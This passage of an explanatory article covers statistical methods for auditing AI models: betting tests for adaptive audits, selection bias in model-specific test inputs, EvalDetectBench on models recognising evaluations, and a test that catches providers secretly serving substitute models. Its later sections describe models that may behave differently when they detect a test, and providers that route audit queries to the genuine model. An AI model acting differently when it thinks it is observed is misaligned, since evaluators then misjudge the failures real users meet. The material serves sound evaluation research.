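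The betting tests used to decide between stated hypotheses solve this problem, because their guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to an auditor who also chooses each input after seeing the earlier results, in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They point out that practitioners often work this way, with only 10 to 50 test cases, and that ordinary statistics can't be used to determine what such a test proves.

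Results from inputs that an auditor chose freely can't estimate the average failure rate. LURE can correct for adaptive choices, but only because it records the probability of each one. Zhou and colleagues therefore test whether a failure mode exists, which they define as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of use and on which the model's average score falls below a threshold. In their experiments the minimum share was 5%. The audit tests two opposed hypotheses:

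- The *model's null hypothesis* states that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the model has one.
- The *auditor's null hypothesis* states that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m tests. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this audit.

The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level without correcting for running two tests. The audit can also end with neither hypothesis rejected.

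Before each test, the auditor names a group of inputs and bets that the model scores below the threshold on it. The auditor then draws an input from the group at random and marks the response. Suppose the threshold is 85% correct and the auditor bets that the model's true score on the group is 60%. If that is right, the auditor needs about 16 tests on average to reach 20 times the starting capital, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis that the model meets the threshold.

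The auditor can choose the groups by any method, including a hunch, a statistical model or another AI system. If no failure mode exists, the model scores at least 85% on every permitted group, so every possible bet loses or breaks even on average, and choosing cleverly among them can't change that. The worst-looking input was misleading because the evaluator chose it after seeing its results, whereas here the auditor chooses the group before collecting a fresh response.

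But the group must make up at least 5% of use, and the auditor has to draw from it at random in proportion to use, so a handpicked trick question doesn't count as a fair bet. If a language model writes the test questions, the audit may find a real weakness that is rarer than 5%, or miss one that the language model seldom writes about.

Exploration can also use up capital. If the auditor spends 30 tests on groups where the model is right 92% of the time, while betting that it is right 60% of the time, the capital typically falls to less than a thousandth of its starting value. One of Zhou and colleagues' methods divides the capital in advance among bets that start at different times. If 2% is reserved for bets from the 31st test onwards, the early losses don't reduce that part. It has to grow a thousandfold to reach the target on its own, but that still takes fewer tests than recovering from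 the losses. Their most powerful method combined this division with bets that adjust to the observed failure share. With a fixed bet, dividing the capital made little difference.

### What the adaptive auditor found

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's results on 448 graduate-level science questions. They set the model's accuracy to at least 85% in biology and physics and lowered it in chemistry.

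| Simulated fault | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large | 25% to 40% |
| Medium | 50% to 75% |
| Small | 60% to 77% |
| None | 92% to 96% |

The adaptive auditor saw the text of the questions but not their subject labels. After each result, it retrained a small set of neural networks to predict which questions the model would get wrong, and tested the group with the lowest predicted scores. When no group's predicted score was below the threshold, it explored questions where a low score was still plausible. A stratified sampler, which knew the subjects and education levels, divided its tests equally among them. Each audit could use up to 250 tests, and Zhou and colleagues repeated every setting 100 times.

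The adaptive auditor detected the faults substantially more often than the stratified sampler. An illustrative example shows why. If a small fault leaves chemistry at 70% and the other two subjects at 90%, sampling the subjects equally gives an average of 83%. This is so close to the 85% threshold that even the best bet would need about 2,800 tests to reach 20 times its capital. Testing only chemistry would take about 42 tests. An auditor who knew the faulty group from the start could finish in 15 to 25.

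Real failures may be harder to find than the simulated fault, which depended on a question's subject. A program can easily learn to tell a chemistry question from a physics question. Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of information. The adaptive auditor again outperformed the stratified sampler and learned to concentrate on the types where the system was least accurate. The test does not cover failures that depend on one exact password, or on anything else that occurs in less than 5% of use.

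### What a passed audit means

A model passes when there is enough evidence to reject the auditor's claim to have a strategy that will find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid statistical test can provide useful evidence about this before the budget of m tests is used up, because the auditor might still find something with the remaining tests. From test m onwards, the auditor's choices count as bets in the model's favor. If the budget is 40 tests, the threshold is 85%, and the model is right 92% of the time on the chosen groups, rejecting the claim takes around 130 further tests.

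A bad auditor passes models easily, and in the simulations the stratified sampler often passed a faulty one. This was mathematically correct, since the model had passed that audit, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people may take it as a sign that the model is robust. A sound model needed many more tests to pass the adaptive audit, because a good auditor keeps picking the groups where the model is weakest.

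They also prove that the gap closes for an ideal auditor. If the strategy is sure to eventually find a failure mode whenever one exists, then as the budget grows, passing the audit comes to mean that no failure mode exists. Nobody can confirm this from a short audit. The betting test therefore corrects for errors caused by early stopping and free choice of groups, but not for a weak search. Planted failures, which Kaur recommends for testing searches, would at least show how weak a search is.

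### A different test for each model

Inputs drawn from a model's own mistakes make it hard to compare that model with others. Suppose models A and B each fail on 30% of inputs, each always fails on the same inputs, and their failures are independent. On a test built from A's failures, A will fail every time and B about 30% of the time, while a test built from B's failures will give the opposite result.

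| Source of the inputs | Failures of A | Failures of B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from use | 30% | 30% |
| Inputs that A failed | 100% | 30% |
| Inputs that B failed | 30% | 100% |
| Inputs that either model failed | 59% | 59% |

Collecting fresh responses wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from the choice of inputs rather than from luck in the responses. A would fail on all the same inputs again. Choosing inputs from both models' failures makes the comparison fair in this example, but it exaggerates both failure rates.

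Testing each model on its own mistakes is no better. Suppose a small model gets 30 easy tasks and 10 hard ones wrong, while a large model gets only the same 10 hard ones wrong. After seeing an error message, the small model corrects 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and the large model corrects 40% of the hard ones. Measured on its own mistakes, the small model corrects 65% and the large model only 40%, even though the large model corrects twice as many of the tasks that both got wrong.

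Gumaan (2026) avoided this problem in *Feedback That Backfires*, which tests whether small language models acting as agents are less likely to repeat a failed tool call when the transcript records the call and its error message. He created the failed calls by altering the correct call for each task according to fixed rules, such as leaving out a required argument or making the tool's name plural, so all six models saw the same ones. If he had instead collected each model's own mistakes, the larger models would have given rarer and harder cases, and difficulty would have varied with model size.

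Recording the failure made the models more likely to choose the failed call again. When they had to divide their probability among four candidate calls, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. Within each model family, the larger model showed this problem less severely. The cases were identical, so differences in difficulty can't explain this.

Fixing the failed calls in advance also made the study less realistic. The failed call was never any model's most likely response before the failure appeared in the transcript. The main measurement therefore shows how models react to mistakes that somebody else put in their transcript. An agent in real use has to recover from calls it was inclined to make, which may be harder.

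Yang and Wang show a similar trade-off in choosing difficult problems. They picked the hardest tenth of their standard mechanics problems without using any model's answers. Their score takes into account whether textbook shortcuts fail, how sensitive the answer is to small numerical errors, and how many physical regimes the problem involves. They fixed the set before running any of the models on it. This selection favored no model, but the problems were too easy, and 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of the 52.

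Yang and Wang then built a harder set, screening its five families of problems on Sonnet 5 during development. The new problems separated the models much better, with scores from 0 to 25 out of 25. Sonnet 5.5 solved 11 problems that Sonnet 5 missed, and missed none that Sonnet 5 solved, but Yang and Wang caution that their choice of families favors this gap. The final problems used new numbers that Sonnet 5 had never seen, which rules out luck on particular problems but doesn't remove the bias, because the families may still be unusually hard for Sonnet 5.

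### The case for model-specific inputs

A test that gives every model the same inputs can miss weaknesses specific to one model. OpenAI's prompts that had made older models fail predicted the direction of change in new models about as well as chance. An evaluator who wants to find a failure before release should choose further inputs based on the new model's responses, even if its results then can't be compared with anyone else's.

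Measuring a model's ability may also require inputs chosen for that model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts and asking about each one. An earlier benchmark asked every model the same five questions, which had been chosen because they worked well for one model. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 20 questions and, for each model, searched for the combination of up to five that best revealed its ability. The fixed questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For GPT-5.4, the fixed questions worked about as well as the ones chosen for it.

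There are 21,699 ways to choose up to five of twenty questions, so the best set will score well partly by luck. Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions and tested the chosen sets on the rest. On the held-out transcripts, the models' own questions still did better than random ones.

Evaluators can still compare models if they use the same procedure for each, including the question pool, selection rule and budget. The result shows how each model does under the best questioning that this procedure can find. For failures, evaluators can also run every model on the inputs found with each of the others, as in the table for models A and B. If each model fails on everything found with it but on little found with the other, neither is clearly worse. These extra tests reveal the selection bias, but an unbiased comparison of failure rates still needs inputs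 that don't depend on either model's responses.

### Inputs that a model may recognize as tests

A search that favors extreme inputs may produce prompts that no ordinary user would send. If the model recognizes them as tests and behaves differently, the results won't apply to real use, even if the evaluator collected fresh responses and stopped at the right time.

Suppose a model fails on 20% of a certain kind of prompt when it classifies them as real, and never fails when it classifies them as tests. If it classifies 80% of the evaluator's prompts and 5% of users' prompts as tests, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 4%, while users will see 19%. Running more of the same tests would only make the 4% estimate more precise.

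EvalDetectBench measures whether a model can tell evaluations from real use when asked. It contains 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, including chats and coding sessions. A transcript's score is the share of questions on which the model classifies it as an evaluation. The model's result is the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. For the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested, this probability ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies, the newest model did best, so later models may do better still.

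The choice of real transcripts affects the result. All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by any other model. Which model wrote the conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts. A benchmark that relied heavily on Claude's conversations as its examples of real use would therefore make models look better at spotting tests than they are. The problem persisted when Li and colleagues had the tested model rewrite up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. Methods that replay real conversations may have the same problem, since replacing the last reply doesn't remove the earlier model's style.

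A high score doesn't show that a model behaves differently in tests. The benchmark asks the model directly, and a model that can answer correctly may never consider the question unless asked. Asking may also suggest the idea, and a model could deliberately answer incorrectly. Li and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

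EvalDetectBench can therefore reveal the problem but can't correct for it. In the example with 4% and 19%, the evaluator would need to know how often the model recognizes each kind of prompt as a test without being asked, and how its behaviour changes when it does. Several research groups have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the activations associated with recognizing a test. Such experiments can help measure the effect, but they require access to the model's internals.

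### Queries that a provider cannot pick out

Auditors sometimes worry that the provider will recognize a test. A company that sells access to an open model might secretly serve a compressed version to save money. If it can identify the auditor's queries, it can send those to the genuine model and everyone else's to the compressed one. The audit would then find nothing wrong, however many queries the auditor sends.

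For this reason, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use prompts that look like those of ordinary users. The auditor also needs a genuine copy of the model to run locally. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor sends each prompt to the provider once and runs it many times on the genuine copy.
2. Each response gets a score for how unexpected its words are to the genuine model.
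3. The auditor finds the rank of the provider's response among the local ones, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and breaks ties at random.
4. A statistical test checks whether the ranks from all the prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the provider serves the genuine model, its response is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones, so about 5% of the ranks should be above 0.95. If 20% are, the provider's model is choosing words that are unlikely under the genuine one. Sending each prompt only once also avoids repeated requests that could give the audit away. Border inputs take far less computation, but the auditor sends random fragments several times at an extreme temperature setting, which a dishonest provider could easily notice.

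With the same number of queries, this test detected substitutions more often than two other statistical tests in all of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. A provider could still serve the cheap model to only some users at random, which would weaken the evidence but not remove it. The method can't check closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, because outside auditors have no genuine copy to compare with.

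An auditor could also send queries that are obviously tests. If the provider passes on those but fails on ordinary queries, this is evidence that it treats tests differently. Only the results on ordinary queries would show what customers receive.
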